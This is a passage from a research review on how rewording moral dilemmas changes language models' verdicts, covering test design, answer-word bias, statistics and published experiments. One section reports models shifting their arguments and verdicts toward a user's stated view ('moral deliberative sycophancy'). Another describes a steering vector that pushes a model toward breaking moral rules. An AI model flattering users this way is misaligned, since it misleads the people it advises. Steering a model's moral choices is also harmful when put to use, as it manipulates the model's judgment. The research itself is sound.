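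For the lever, researchers can replace "five people" with "five parcels" in the background and in the final sentence. Pulling the lever would then sacrifice a person to save parcels, but the word "save" would stay. They can also make "kill" harmless, as in "Pulling the lever will kill the engine", which stops the trolley before it reaches anyone. A model that follows the facts should reject saving the parcels and approve of killing the engine. The model that always answers no has a fact shift of zero, which distinguishes it from one that follows the facts. These edits should be less strange than some of those in Schröder and colleagues' experiment, so that a model does not treat them as typing errors.

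Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, used both kinds of pair. They took 50 medical dilemmas, such as whether to continue intensive care for a very premature baby, and had a model reword the phrases that expressed a value, changing between 20% and 100% of the words. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro departed from their usual recommendation in fewer than 9% of runs at every level of rewording, which was not significantly different from the 3% when the text was identical. They departed from it much more often when an edit reversed the content, for instance by making a patient prefer the other treatment, so they were not simply ignoring the text. However, the rewording was not designed to make an option sound better or worse, so the result is only weak evidence about the effect of words like "save" and "kill".

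*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) likewise measures the stability and quality of judgment separately. It tests stability by reversing the order of presentation in 1,267 scenarios. It tests quality by checking whether a model resists a user's slanted account of a conflict and whether it finds the right moral in 709 fables and rewritten versions of them.

### Paraphrases, length and position

A single pair of sentences may differ in an accidental way, such as formality, so each frame needs several paraphrases. The saving frame might also read "Five people will live if someone pulls the lever" or "Pulling the lever rescues five people". If the frame matters, most saving versions should produce more yes answers than most loss versions.

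*Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to 756 cases in law, finance, medicine and simulated robotics. In one legal case, someone wants to sue a national chain whose local branch has closed, and the right category is "courts". Some questions name that category ("Is this a courts question?") and others name a wrong one ("Is this a consumer question?"). Most come in three paraphrases, and the yes-or-no questions also have a negated form, such as "This is not a courts question, correct?" Negation reverses the correct answer, so a model can't score well just by agreeing.

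The nine open-weight models had up to 70 billion parameters and answered without writing out their reasoning. In the multiple-choice version, they were right 55–62% of the time when the question was neutral, 70–90% when it named the right answer, and 48–62% when it named a wrong one. On the yes-or-no questions, they averaged 52–61%, compared with about 50% for guessing, and no model answered every version of any case correctly.

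That last result is less bad than it sounds, because each case had about 63 yes-or-no versions. Even a model with 95% accuracy and independent errors would get all of them right in only about 4% of cases. Since a score that requires every answer to be right depends so heavily on the number of versions, it is more useful to report the average for each frame and the variation between paraphrases. The questions also concerned facts and categories, not moral verdicts, so they illustrate the method more than they show how models judge dilemmas.

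Ordinary paraphrases also give researchers a baseline for the effect of loaded wording. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on moral, medical and legal decisions and on conflicts between social roles. When they made an option more vivid, the models changed their decisions in 9–17% of cases on average, but plain paraphrases changed them in 11–19%. Without that baseline, the vivid wording would have seemed to matter. Telling scenarios from the standpoint of a particular value had a clearer effect, changing 36–47% of decisions, compared with 18–22% for paraphrases.

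The versions should also match in length and in the position of the changed word, because a model may respond to either. Liga and colleagues built pairs of phrases with the same number of tokens and the edit in the same place, and showed each phrase with and without the cue word "morally". In research on people, *Moral judgment reloaded* uses "kill" and "save" only in the second paragraph of every dilemma, and the question uses verbs such as "throw" and "keep". In the lever design, the sentence under test could come before the background in half of the prompts and after it in the rest.

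### Answer words and repeated runs

A mild preference for "no" mostly cancels out of the lever pair's wording shift, but a strong one could push both percentages close to zero and hide the shift. Huang measures such preferences by asking both "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" Let p₊ be the probability that the model favours the act when doing so requires a "yes", and p₋ the probability when it requires a "no". Then:

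stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1

answer-word pull = p₊ − p₋

Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Do you approve?" 30% of the time and "no" to "Do you oppose?" 80% of the time. Its stance is +0.10, a slight preference for the act, but the answer-word pull is −0.50, a strong preference for "no". Someone who asked only the first question would conclude that the model rejects the act.

Huang also varied which answer came first and replaced "yes" and "no" with labels such as A and B. The experiment covered 20 dilemmas and ten recent models, some at several levels of reasoning. All 23 combinations of model and settings showed at least one bias towards a form of answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a pull of −0.91, of which −0.70 came from the answer word and −0.21 from the printed order. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning seemed almost unbiased when Huang only reversed the question (−0.08). With the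 A and B labels, it showed a preference for the affirmative verdict (+0.42), whichever label that verdict had, so swapping "yes" and "no" is not a sufficient check.

Researchers can also let the model state its decision in its own words and have another model classify the reply. Huang's two classifiers agreed on 99.3% of replies, and the resulting verdicts had a median correlation of .87 with the model's separate ratings.

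Running each version repeatedly measures how much the model's answers vary when the wording stays the same. The runs should use the same settings and model version, and alternate between wordings so that an unannounced update affects both. An update can change the results considerably. When Chandak and colleagues repeated their test with GPT-5.6 Sol, its majority recommendation differed from GPT-5.2's on 6 of the 50 cases.

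### Checking the items with people

A same-facts pair is only useful if readers agree that the facts are the same. Hwang and colleagues describe a post "with harmful ideology" in one place and call it "a contested idea raising an open debate" in another. A reader could reasonably think the second post is less harmful. They checked factual equivalence using a language model's scores, which agreed fairly well with human ratings (correlations of .62 to .81) but could still miss a disputed item like this one.

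Two reviewers for van Nuenen and Sachdeva checked 100 of the altered dilemmas and agreed that all of them preserved the central conflict. Liga and colleagues had five people rate 242 pairs without knowing what the study expected. They kept a pair only if at least four raters judged the intended version better and identified the intended kind of standard in it, such as morality or etiquette. The researchers set this rule in advance, and 227 pairs passed.

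For the lever scenario, raters who don't know the purpose of the study could each read one version and answer factual questions about who is in danger, how many people die in each case and what causes the deaths. If the answers match across versions, the explicit facts are the same. The raters could also say what the writer seems to think of the act and whether the person at the lever seems to intend the death. If these answers differed between versions, that would suggest that "kill" conveys something that "save" does not, which would make reasonable inference a more plausible explanation.

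A separate group should give moral verdicts on the same versions, to provide a human benchmark for these particular sentences.

### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what each explanation would predict for the lever tests if it were the only cause of the wording shift.

| Test | Human framing effect | Lexical shortcut | Reasonable inference | Recall of the experiment | Answer-word bias | Random variation |
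|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare "save five" with "kill one" | More yes to "save" | More yes to "save" | More yes to "save" | More yes to "save" | Little or no shift | No consistent shift |
| Replace "kill" with "end one person's life" | Shift mostly remains | Shift disappears | Shift shrinks if the phrase implies less blame | Shift remains if the case is still recognisable | Little or no shift | No consistent shift |
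| Add an idle "kill" to the "save" version | No change | Fewer yes answers | No change | No change | No change | No consistent change |
| Change the facts but keep the words | Verdict changes | Verdict barely changes | Verdict changes | Familiar verdict remains | Verdict barely changes | Verdict changes on average |
| Swap what "yes" and "no" mean | Same judgment | Same judgment | Same judgment | Same judgment | Judgment reverses | No consistent change |
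| Disguise the famous case | Shift remains | Shift remains | Shift remains | Shift shrinks | Little or no shift | No consistent shift |
| Repeat the same prompt | Fewer changes than between wordings | Fewer changes than between wordings | Fewer changes than between wordings | Fewer changes than between wordings | Few changes | As many changes as between wordings |

The idle "kill" is the most direct test of a lexical shortcut, because no other explanation predicts fewer yes answers there. A real model's answers may have several causes, in which case the results should fall between these predictions.

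The boundary conditions of the disease problem allow tests that the lever can't. A simple aversion to "die" can't produce even the standard effect, so a shortcut would have to depend on the whole prompt, with "saved" pushing the model toward the sure programme and "die" pushing it toward the gamble. If such a shortcut is responsible, the effect should be the same in every variant that keeps those words.

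The reasonable-inference explanation predicts different results. The last column shows DeKay's predictions for people who read each incomplete number or probability as "at least" that amount, along with the obvious prediction for "exactly".

| Change to the disease problem | Effect in people | Shortcut for "saved" and "die" | "At least" reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the zero outcome from the gamble | Disappears or nearly disappears | Unchanged | Disappears |
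| Leave only the zero outcome in the gamble | Grows | Unchanged | Grows |
| State both outcomes of the sure programme | Shrinks | Unchanged | Disappears |
| Describe the sure programme only as "not saved" or "not die" | Reverses | Unchanged | Reverses |
| Write "exactly 200" | Remains | Unchanged | Disappears |

The effect would also stay the same if the model were repeating the published result, unless it had learned the results of these variants too. Changing the disease and the numbers but keeping "saved" and "die" should weaken an effect that comes from recall more than one that comes from a lexical shortcut. Keeping the famous story but writing "survive" and "perish" should weaken the shortcut effect more. Answer-word bias and random variation should not produce a consistent framing effect in any row, as long as the order and labels of the programmes vary.

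### Comparing a model with people

Runs of the same model share the same parameters and training, so counting them as separate participants exaggerates the sample size and makes the results look too precise, as Lin (2025) argues in *From Prompts to Constructs*. A model's variation between runs also doesn't reproduce disagreement between people. In 24 of Chandak and colleagues' 50 cases, no more than 70% of 25 physicians chose the same recommendation. The median model gave the same recommendation in at least nine of ten runs on 82% of the cases, and its answers were no more variable on cases that divided the physicians.

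This small spread also distorts Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation. Suppose a change of frame moves the average rating by 0.3 points on a seven-point scale for both people and a model. If the standard deviation is 1.5 for people's ratings and 0.3 for the model's, d is 0.2 for people and 1.0 for the model. The model would seem five times as sensitive, even though its average moved by the same amount. Researchers should compare the change in points, or in the probability of a yes answer, and report d only as a supplement.

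#### More dilemmas or more runs

Extra runs make the estimate for one dilemma more precise, but they do not show whether the result holds for other dilemmas. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) therefore recommends basing the sample size on groups of related answers rather than individual answers. Huang likewise uses the number of dilemmas as the sample size, at most 18 per comparison, although the experiment produced 1.35 million answers.

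If wording shifts vary between dilemmas with a standard deviation of τ, the standard error of the average shift is roughly:

√((τ² + v ÷ n) ÷ J)

J is the number of dilemmas, n is the number of runs per version, and v is the variance that single runs contribute, about 0.4 for typical percentages. If τ is 0.30, an invented value, then 20 dilemmas with 100 runs per version give a standard error of 0.069. Ten times as many runs would reduce it only to 0.067. Using 80 dilemmas with 25 runs per version keeps the total at 4,000 answers but reduces the standard error to 0.036.

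A mixed-effects regression can account for differences between dilemmas and between paraphrases by letting the effects of frame and word vary across them. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that studies with one answer per prompt can mistake random variation for an effect of the prompt. Because answers are easy to collect, researchers could also try many words and report only those that produced an effect, so they should specify the main comparisons in advance.

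#### Agreement dilemma by dilemma

A model's average wording shift can match people's even when the two differ on every dilemma. Suppose people's shifts on four dilemmas are 0.30, 0.20, 0.05 and −0.05, and a model's are −0.05, 0.05, 0.20 and 0.30. Both average 0.125, but the model is most sensitive where people are least sensitive, and the correlation between the two sets is −1. The correlation is more informative than the average because a model that shared the human framing effect should have large shifts on the same dilemmas as people.

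Comparisons between models and people should use the shifts in verdicts that rewording causes, rather than the verdicts themselves, because a model can agree with people about which acts are wrong and still respond to quite different changes in wording.

Random error in the estimates also lowers the correlation. The highest correlation to expect is the square root of the product of the model's and people's reliabilities. Reliability here is the correlation between two independent estimates of the same shifts. With reliabilities of 0.8 for the model and 0.5 for people, even a perfect underlying match would produce a correlation of only about 0.63. Researchers can estimate the human reliability by splitting participants into two random halves and correlating the halves' wording shifts.

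#### Fresh sessions and conversations

If each prompt starts a fresh session, the model has no access to its answer to the other version. This resembles a human experiment in which each participant reads only one frame, except that both percentages come from the same model, so there are no differences between groups of people to allow for. Some chat services remember earlier sessions, so it is safer to send each prompt as a separate request with no history, as Huang did.

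If both versions appear in one conversation, the first answer becomes part of the prompt for the second, so the model might say yes to "kill" only because it has just said yes to "save". Researchers should put each version first half of the time, and ask the same version twice to see how often the model repeats its answer. Results from these conversations are best compared with results from people who saw both frames. If each version is given in a fresh session, the better comparison is with people who saw only one.

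### What the design cannot settle

Verdicts alone cannot show what process produced them. Dasdan and colleagues propose paraphrase tests like these for their vocabulary-trap hypothesis, but say researchers must also intervene on the suspected features inside the model to show that those features cause the verdicts to change.

The design also can't fully separate framing from reasonable inference. Raters can confirm that the explicit facts match and report what they infer from each version, but no set of questions covers everything the wording might suggest. If people infer more blame from "kill" and also judge the act more harshly, the inference may have caused the judgment, or they may have inferred the blame because they already disliked the act.

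A negative result applies only to the words that researchers tested. A model unaffected by an idle "kill" could still have a shortcut for "murder", "innocent", or another untested word.

A shortcut can also be more complicated than a reaction to one word. A model might have learned that "kill" is bad except in place names, after "not" and before "the engine". It would pass the tests above but still fail on an exception it had not learned. The more exceptions it learns, the harder it is to distinguish its verdicts from those of a model that follows the meaning of the sentence. Researchers therefore have to keep writing new sentences that are unlikely to resemble the training data.

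## What happens to models' moral verdicts when dilemmas are reworded

The main experiments on reworded moral dilemmas don't vary the frame and the word separately, so they can't show whether models share the human framing effect or rely on lexical shortcuts. They do narrow the possibilities, because many changed verdicts come from the form of the question or answer, and others are plausible responses to new information. Three of the experiments also tested people, who responded differently from the models each time.

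### Inaction and the word "no"

People often prefer a harm that results from doing nothing to an equal or smaller harm that results from acting, a tendency psychologists call *omission bias*. Cheung and colleagues compared this bias in people and models in their preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*. In the first experiment, a representative US sample of 285 people answered 22 dilemmas. GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 also answered them, either as advisers or in the role of a participant. The models were more altruistic than people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good. In the others, which set a better overall outcome against a moral rule, the models usually favoured inaction, and more strongly than people did.

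A second experiment, which had 490 human participants according to the preprint, confirmed the omission bias. Cheung and colleagues also report a bias towards answering "no" in every model except GPT-4o, but not in people.

Reversing the question, as Huang did, separates these biases. A model that prefers inaction should say no to "Should you pull the lever?" and yes to "Should you leave the lever alone?" A model that merely prefers "no" will say no to both. These numbers are invented:

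| | Omission bias only | "No" bias only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" to "Should you pull the lever?" | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| "No" to "Should you leave the lever alone?" | 20% | 80% | 60% |
| Average support for pulling the lever | 20% | 50% | 35% |
| Average share of "no" answers | 50% | 80% | 75% |

The first question gives the same result for the first two models, but their averages differ because one model's answers consistently go against pulling the lever and the other's favor neither choice. The comparison with people matters because leaving the lever alone may be right, so low support for pulling it is not necessarily a bias.

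Even with the question reversed, a model might favour leaving the lever alone either because it is the passive choice or because it keeps the rule against killing. Telling these reasons apart requires dilemmas in which doing nothing breaks a rule, for example by failing to keep a promise.

The "no" bias can't be a human framing effect, because people didn't show it. A trigger word in the dilemma can't explain it, because the facts and the physical act stay the same when the question changes. Random variation would not consistently favour one answer. The remaining explanation is answer-word bias. Omission bias is different because it is a preference between acting and not acting, so a model could have it without being sensitive to wording.

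Cheung and colleagues then used everyday dilemmas. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that the models again showed strong omission and yes–no biases and that people did not. If people showed neither bias, the models' omission bias persisted where the human one disappeared, so the two would differ in when they appear as well as in size.

Only the chat-tuned version of Llama 3.1 leaned towards "no", so its tendency probably did not come directly from human writing. The comparison with the base version is imperfect, because a base model just continues a text and may not treat a question as a request for advice.

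### Small edits and a change of narrator

van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested a wider range of changes. They collected 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a forum on Reddit where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each post in several ways, and four other models decided whether the narrator, the other person, everyone or no one was at fault. The models could also ask for more information. The experiment produced about 129,000 verdicts on the altered posts.

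Surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one, such as a remark about the weather. Changes in point of view either retold the story in the third person or kept the first person but removed the forum's own vocabulary. The last column of the table shows how often three runs of the original post did not all produce the same verdict.

| Model | Surface edits | Changed point of view | Three runs not identical |
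|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 13.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 9.8% |
| All four | 7.5% | 24.3% | 8.3% |

van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the effect of surface edits lies largely within the noise floor, but their comparison probably makes the noise floor look too high. They compared one verdict on each edited post with the most common of three verdicts on the original. The last column instead counts a post if any of its three verdicts differed, which gives it more chances to show a disagreement. If a model is choosing between two verdicts, a fourth run of the original would differ from the majority only one third to two thirds as often. The comparable noise floor is then about 3% to 5.5%, so surface edits probably had a small effect of their own. Some of that may be reasonable, since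 one edit removed the narrator's height and weight from a story about body image.

The effect of point of view is too large to be random variation. Third-person versions changed 27.3% of verdicts and first-person versions 21.3%, mostly by moving blame from one person to everyone or no one. But the original posts were already in the first person, so the 21.3% reflects a change of vocabulary more than of narrator. In one post, "AITA" (short for "Am I the asshole") became "Am I at fault". Those questions differ because someone can be partly at fault without being an asshole.

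No people judged the rewritten posts, so we can't tell whether the point-of-view result is humanlike. Earlier human studies changed who acts in the story rather than who tells it, so they don't provide the missing comparison, and the effect they found disappeared in a larger study.

Reasonable inference could explain part of the result, since readers may trust an account that seems to come from an outsider more than a narrator's account of their own quarrel. A lexical shortcut is also possible, but the third-person version changed too many words at once to test for one.

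### Labels, layout and instructions

Some verdicts change even when the dilemma stays the same. van Nuenen and Sachdeva took 1,200 original and altered posts and varied only the instructions. One format asked for the verdict before the explanation, another asked for the explanation first, and a third moved the instructions into the system message, a separate text that developers use to direct a model. On average, any two formats produced the same verdict 67.6% of the time. On unaltered posts, GPT-4.1 changed 39% of its verdicts when the instructions moved to the system message, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 11%.

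The researchers also gave the models the posts without asking for a verdict. On unaltered posts, the share of replies that blamed the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and 21% of replies gave no verdict. More than half of the verdicts changed, but classification errors may account for some of the changes. Another model sorted the free-form replies into categories, and when two people sorted a sample, they agreed on only 66.1% of the replies.

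van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the format matters more than any of their changes to the story. The figures don't quite support this, because they come from different mixtures of posts. In the full collection, 55.6% of the original verdicts blamed the other person, which was the most stable verdict. The 1,200 posts contained equal numbers of the four main verdicts, so a larger share of them had verdicts that change easily.

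Four models that reason before answering, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, still changed 19.4% of their verdicts overall on these posts.

Oh and Demberg found an even stronger dependence on format in the *Moral Machine*, a set of dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes fail. In each dilemma, the model chooses between two cases in which different characters die. Changing the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed 53% of the answers from Llama 2 7B, 38% from Mistral 7B, 36% from Llama 3 8B and 20% from Llama 3.1 70B. Llama 3.1 70B answered 12.6% of the dilemmas the same way in all 16 versions of the prompt, which also varied the order of the cases and the punctuation. The other three models did so for at most 1.3%.

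A model's habit of choosing the same option label can look like a moral value. In an earlier Moral Machine study by Kazuhiro Takemoto, choosing "Case 1" was about three times as likely to spare the larger group as the smaller one, and about three times as likely to spare pets as humans. A model that always chose "Case 1" would have seemed to care about the number of lives and to prefer pets to people. When Oh and Demberg balanced the options, some of the apparent preferences disappeared.

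They also tested prompts with an obvious right answer, in which one case killed people and the other spared them. The models did well on these in every format, which shows they could follow the instructions. Llama 3.1 70B was also most consistent about saving more lives and saving humans over pets. Format therefore seems to matter most when a model has no firm preference, as the formula for firm and uncertain verdicts predicts.

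Random variation probably accounts for some of these changes, but it can't explain why Llama 2 7B chose "(B)" almost every time it gave a valid answer under the new labels. The human framing effect or a trigger word in the story can't explain it either, because the labels "(A)" and "(B)" don't describe what happens to anyone. The models are old, but Huang found similar biases in much newer ones.

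### The speaker's feelings and opinions

Other rewordings add a feeling or opinion without changing the act. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) had GPT-5.1 add emotions to 4,678 short descriptions of everyday acts whose morality people dispute. One version read, "Feeling relief, I completely cut my teenage daughter from the internet", and another replaced relief with sadness. Seven models rated each act's acceptability from 1 to 7, and four people rated 100 of the acts. The table shows how much adding an emotion changed the average rating.

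| Who rated the acts | Positive emotion | Negative emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | +1.21 | −1.15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.92 | −0.52 |
| gpt-oss-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 |
| Qwen3 30B | +0.64 | +0.15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.47 | −0.45 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| People | +0.20 | +0.25 |

Saim and Jiang conclude that people lack the models' tendency to approve more after a positive emotion and less after a negative one. Only one of the four people showed that pattern. The smallest models differ greatly from people, but it is doubtful that GPT-5.1 does, because its average shifts fall within the range of the four individuals' shifts. Those ran from −0.05 to +0.47 for positive emotions and from −0.26 to +0.85 for negative ones.

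The paper's most striking figure, that emotions reversed moral judgments in up to 20% of cases, comes from a second collection, which contains 1,008 claims about what someone deserves. The claims form groups of four, two reasonable and two unreasonable. For example, it is reasonable to expect your boyfriend to take you to dinner because it is your anniversary, but not because you cheated on him. A judgment is reversed when the unreasonable claims in a group receive a higher average rating than the reasonable ones. That happened in 20% of groups for Llama 3.1 8B with negative emotions, but in only 3% or 4% for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. Those lower rates may be little more than random variation.

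Some emotions didn't fit the pattern. Remorse made acts more acceptable to the models, and relief could make them less acceptable, which is the opposite of what a simple reaction to pleasant and unpleasant words would produce. Reasonable inference explains this better, since remorse suggests that someone recognises a wrong, while relief may suggest that they expected trouble. But the experiment can't rule out that the models learned separate associations for the words "remorse" and "relief".

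These pairs don't keep the facts strictly the same either. Some of the sentences began with "Out of" and an emotion, and anger is a different motive from compassion. Many people think motives matter morally.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva's experiment raises a similar problem. They added sentences meant to make the narrator look better or worse, which changed 10.8% of verdicts. A remark that other people blamed the narrator raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 percentage points. But self-defence backfired, raising that share by 1.9 points. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea with caffeine, which makes her anxious. When "I don't think I did anything wrong here" replaced his closing question, three of the four models went from blaming no one to blaming him.

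van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that models find a narrator less credible when he defends himself. People might react in the same way, since a man who asks whether he was wrong seems more open to criticism than one who denies it. But the new sentence also contains the word "wrong", so a shortcut for that word predicts the same result. Replacing the sentence with "I think I handled this well" would help to separate the explanations.

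A user's opinion can also affect a model's verdict. Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, simulated 48,000 conversations about 200 dilemmas with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro. Another model scored each reply from −1 ("definitely do not do it") to 1 ("definitely do it"). In some conversations, the user said early on that they thought they should or should not perform the act.

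GPT-5.4 Pro and the two Gemini models moved towards the user's view by an average of 0.04 to 0.13 points, or 2% to 6.5% of the scale, though some individual scores moved by as much as 1.5 points. Claude Opus 4.6 did not change significantly. The models were also more likely to offer arguments for the user's preference. Tennant and colleagues call this *moral deliberative sycophancy*, meaning that a model adapts its reasons as well as its verdict to please the user. A user's opinion can be relevant to good advice, but it doesn't justify presenting the arguments less evenly.

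Irrelevant remarks about the weather had no effect, and neither did writing new remarks in capital letters. Relevant new facts moved the average score by up to 0.66 points, so the models weren't just repeating their first answer. These results suggest that extra text alone doesn't change a verdict. But they don't test for lexical shortcuts, because remarks about the weather contain no moral vocabulary. An equally irrelevant remark containing "kill" would be a better test.

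### The order of arguments in a conversation

Tennant and colleagues also gave the models one argument for an act and one against it, and varied which came first. In 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model, reversing the order changed whether the model recommended the act. Presenting the arguments over two messages instead of one changed the recommendation in 10% to 24% of cases. The order significantly affected average scores only when the arguments came in separate messages, and then the later argument had more influence.

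Tennant and colleagues used settings that make the models' answers nearly repeatable, but they did not repeat runs to measure how much the answers still vary by chance. Some of the changed recommendations counted in these percentages may therefore be random, but chance does not explain the consistent advantage of the later argument.

The order effect is also unlikely to be a lexical shortcut, because both orders contain the same arguments in the same words. The models may be drawing a reasonable inference from the order. When a user hears advice and then raises an objection, the objection may seem to be what worries them most. Two arguments in one message give no such hint, which would explain why order mattered less in that case.

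People also show order effects, but the human experiments mostly changed the order of whole dilemmas. Because people weren't tested in the same conversations, we can't tell whether the models give the later argument more weight than people would. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro are the most recent models tested in these experiments on reworded dilemmas, and their developers have since released newer ones.

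### Extra consequences, suffering and family ties

In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer tested the largest range of models and compared them with people dilemma by dilemma. They started with 302 dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule, such as "Do not kill" or "Do not break the law". In one dilemma, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. GPT-4o wrote up to three new versions of each, all designed to make breaking the rule more attractive.

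The 22 models ranged from 4 billion to more than 600 billion parameters and included GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model answered every version 60 times, across three question forms and both orders of the options, so a preference for one label or position should largely cancel out. In the survey, 132 people judged 20 of the dilemmas, seeing only one version of each.

The table shows the average wording shift towards breaking the rule, in percentage points. The model figures are calculated from published results on the 108 dilemmas that had all three new versions.

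| What the new version adds | In the hostage dilemma | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences | Killing the leader could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes | 10.4 | 8.3 |
| Suffering | The hostages scream and plead for help | 6.4 | 10.5 |
| A relationship | The hostages are your family | 5.3 | 12.2 |

Most of these shifts are not framing effects, because the facts differ. The first change adds a benefit of killing the leader. The second comes closest to keeping the facts the same, since anyone would expect hostages to be terrified, but it still adds detail about their suffering. The third changes who the victims are, and many people believe they have special duties to their family. A model that responded correctly to moral reasons could show all three shifts.

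Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they did not test versions with morally irrelevant additions. A clause such as "which could prevent innocent deaths" adds both a reason and the words "innocent" and "deaths", so the experiment can't show whether the reason or the words moved the verdict. The experiment does make it unlikely that random variation or a preference for certain answer labels explains the average shifts.

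Nineteen of the 22 models usually kept the rule in the original dilemmas, but models that were stricter on average shifted about as much as more lenient ones when the dilemmas were changed. Letting two models reason first also made little difference. With reasoning, GPT-5.1's shift for added consequences went from 5.3 to 6.2 points, and Qwen3 8B's fell from 17.5 to 11.6, the largest change.

#### Agreement with people

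The averages suggest that consequences matter most to models and relationships matter most to people. Sauter and Schirmer propose that models respond best to reasons stated outright in the text, while people rely more on intuition. The evidence about people is weak. The 95% confidence intervals for the three human shifts overlap heavily (4 to 13, 4 to 18 and 5 to 19 points), so another survey could easily rank them differently. The survey also told people to follow their gut feeling, which may have reduced the influence of consequences.

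Sauter and Schirmer also checked whether the same dilemmas produced large shifts in people and models. They used rank correlations, which are 1 if the dilemmas have the same order in both and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. These are four of the models:

| Model | Consequences | Suffering | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
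| GPT-4o mini | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 Mistral 7B | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.18 |

Across all 22 models, the three correlations average about 0.20, 0.13 and 0.18. With only 20 dilemmas, a correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be statistically significant, and only 6 of the 66 did. Agreement with humans on the original dilemmas was also a poor predictor of these correlations. OpenHermes, for example, matched the human preference on only 35% of the original dilemmas but had two of the highest correlations.

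This weak agreement is partly due to the small human sample. If people saw the versions in equal numbers, only about 33 judged each version of a dilemma. With groups that small, chance alone would make the measured shifts vary between dilemmas with a standard deviation of about 11 points. The observed standard deviations were about 11 points for consequences, 15 for suffering and 16 for relationships. The survey therefore gives almost no information about which dilemmas make people more sensitive to consequences, so the low correlations there are weak evidence about the models. For suffering and relationships, roughly half of the variance seems to be real. Even a model that perfectly matched people's true shifts would then have a correlation of only about 0.7 with the survey results, and the average correlations are far below that.

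People and models differed clearly on some dilemmas. In a dilemma about whether to ban a controversial user from a social media platform, mentioning the harm a ban would prevent shifted people's judgments moderately but completely reversed some models' choices. In another, a soldier had orders to stand down while civilians were in danger. All three additions shifted people's judgments a lot but hardly changed the models'. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that training models to follow instructions makes them treat an order inside a story as binding. If so, this difference comes from the models' training to obey, which neither the human framing effect nor a shortcut for emotional words would predict.

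#### Steering the shift

Sauter and Schirmer also tried to control these shifts by changing the hidden state inside Llama 3.1 8B. For each pair of dilemmas, they took the hidden state at the end of the new version and subtracted the hidden state at the end of the original. They then averaged the differences:

s = Σ wᵢ(hᵢ,new − hᵢ,original) ÷ Σ wᵢ

Here *h* is the hidden state at one layer of the model, and *i* numbers the pairs. The weight *wᵢ* is the amount by which the new version raised the probability of breaking the rule, or zero if it did not raise it. The result, *s*, is a list of numbers called a steering vector. While the model read a new dilemma, they added a multiple of this vector to its hidden state:

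h′ = h + αs

They then rescaled the result to its original length. A positive α should strengthen the effect of the added context, and a negative α should weaken it.

This worked on 32 dilemmas held out of the calculation. As α rose to 5, the model shifted further towards breaking the rule. As α fell to −5, the average shift dropped to zero and then became negative. The model's scores on tests of general knowledge, language and ethics changed by only about 1 to 3 percentage points. Written instructions to ignore or emphasise the context controlled the model less reliably.

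The experiment shows that changing the hidden state along this direction changes the verdict, but not that the direction represents suffering, family ties or any other kind of context. The weights favour pairs in which the model became more willing to break the rule, so the vector may partly represent a general preference for the rule-breaking option. The negative shifts are consistent with this. A vector that only removed the effect of the added context should return the verdict to its original level, but this one could make the model stricter than it was without the context. Testing the vector on dilemmas with no suffering or family ties, where it should have little effect if it represents only those things, would help show what it controls.

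## Gain and loss wording, and whether models are recalling the experiment

Many tests of framing in language models use the disease problem, a choice between a programme with a guaranteed outcome and a gamble. Textbooks and research papers have repeated the human results since 1981, usually next to the problem. A model's training data may include both, so the model could reproduce the human pattern simply by repeating the published answers.

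Familiarity can also hide a framing effect. The same texts explain that the two versions are equivalent, so a model that recognises the problem may answer it consistently even if wording still affects its answers to other problems. In *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence* (2023), three chatbots each chose one programme under gain wording and the other under loss wording. Google's Bard, one of the three, answered consistently when the researchers retested it in August 2023, after an update. The update may have made Bard less sensitive to wording in general, or only better at this problem. Repeating the same problem can't show which.

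*Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* (Jones and Steinhardt, 2022) kept the deadly disease from the famous version but varied the number of people affected (from 60 to 6,000), the fraction that the sure option would save, and the order and labels of the options. This made 704 prompts. The table shows how often GPT-3 chose the gamble.

| Share of people the sure option saves | "Saved" wording | "Die" wording |
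|---|---|---|
| Less than half | 11.3% | 60.0% |
| Half | 21.9% | 46.9% |
| More than half | 84.4% | 93.8% |
| All prompts | 45.4% | 74.1% |
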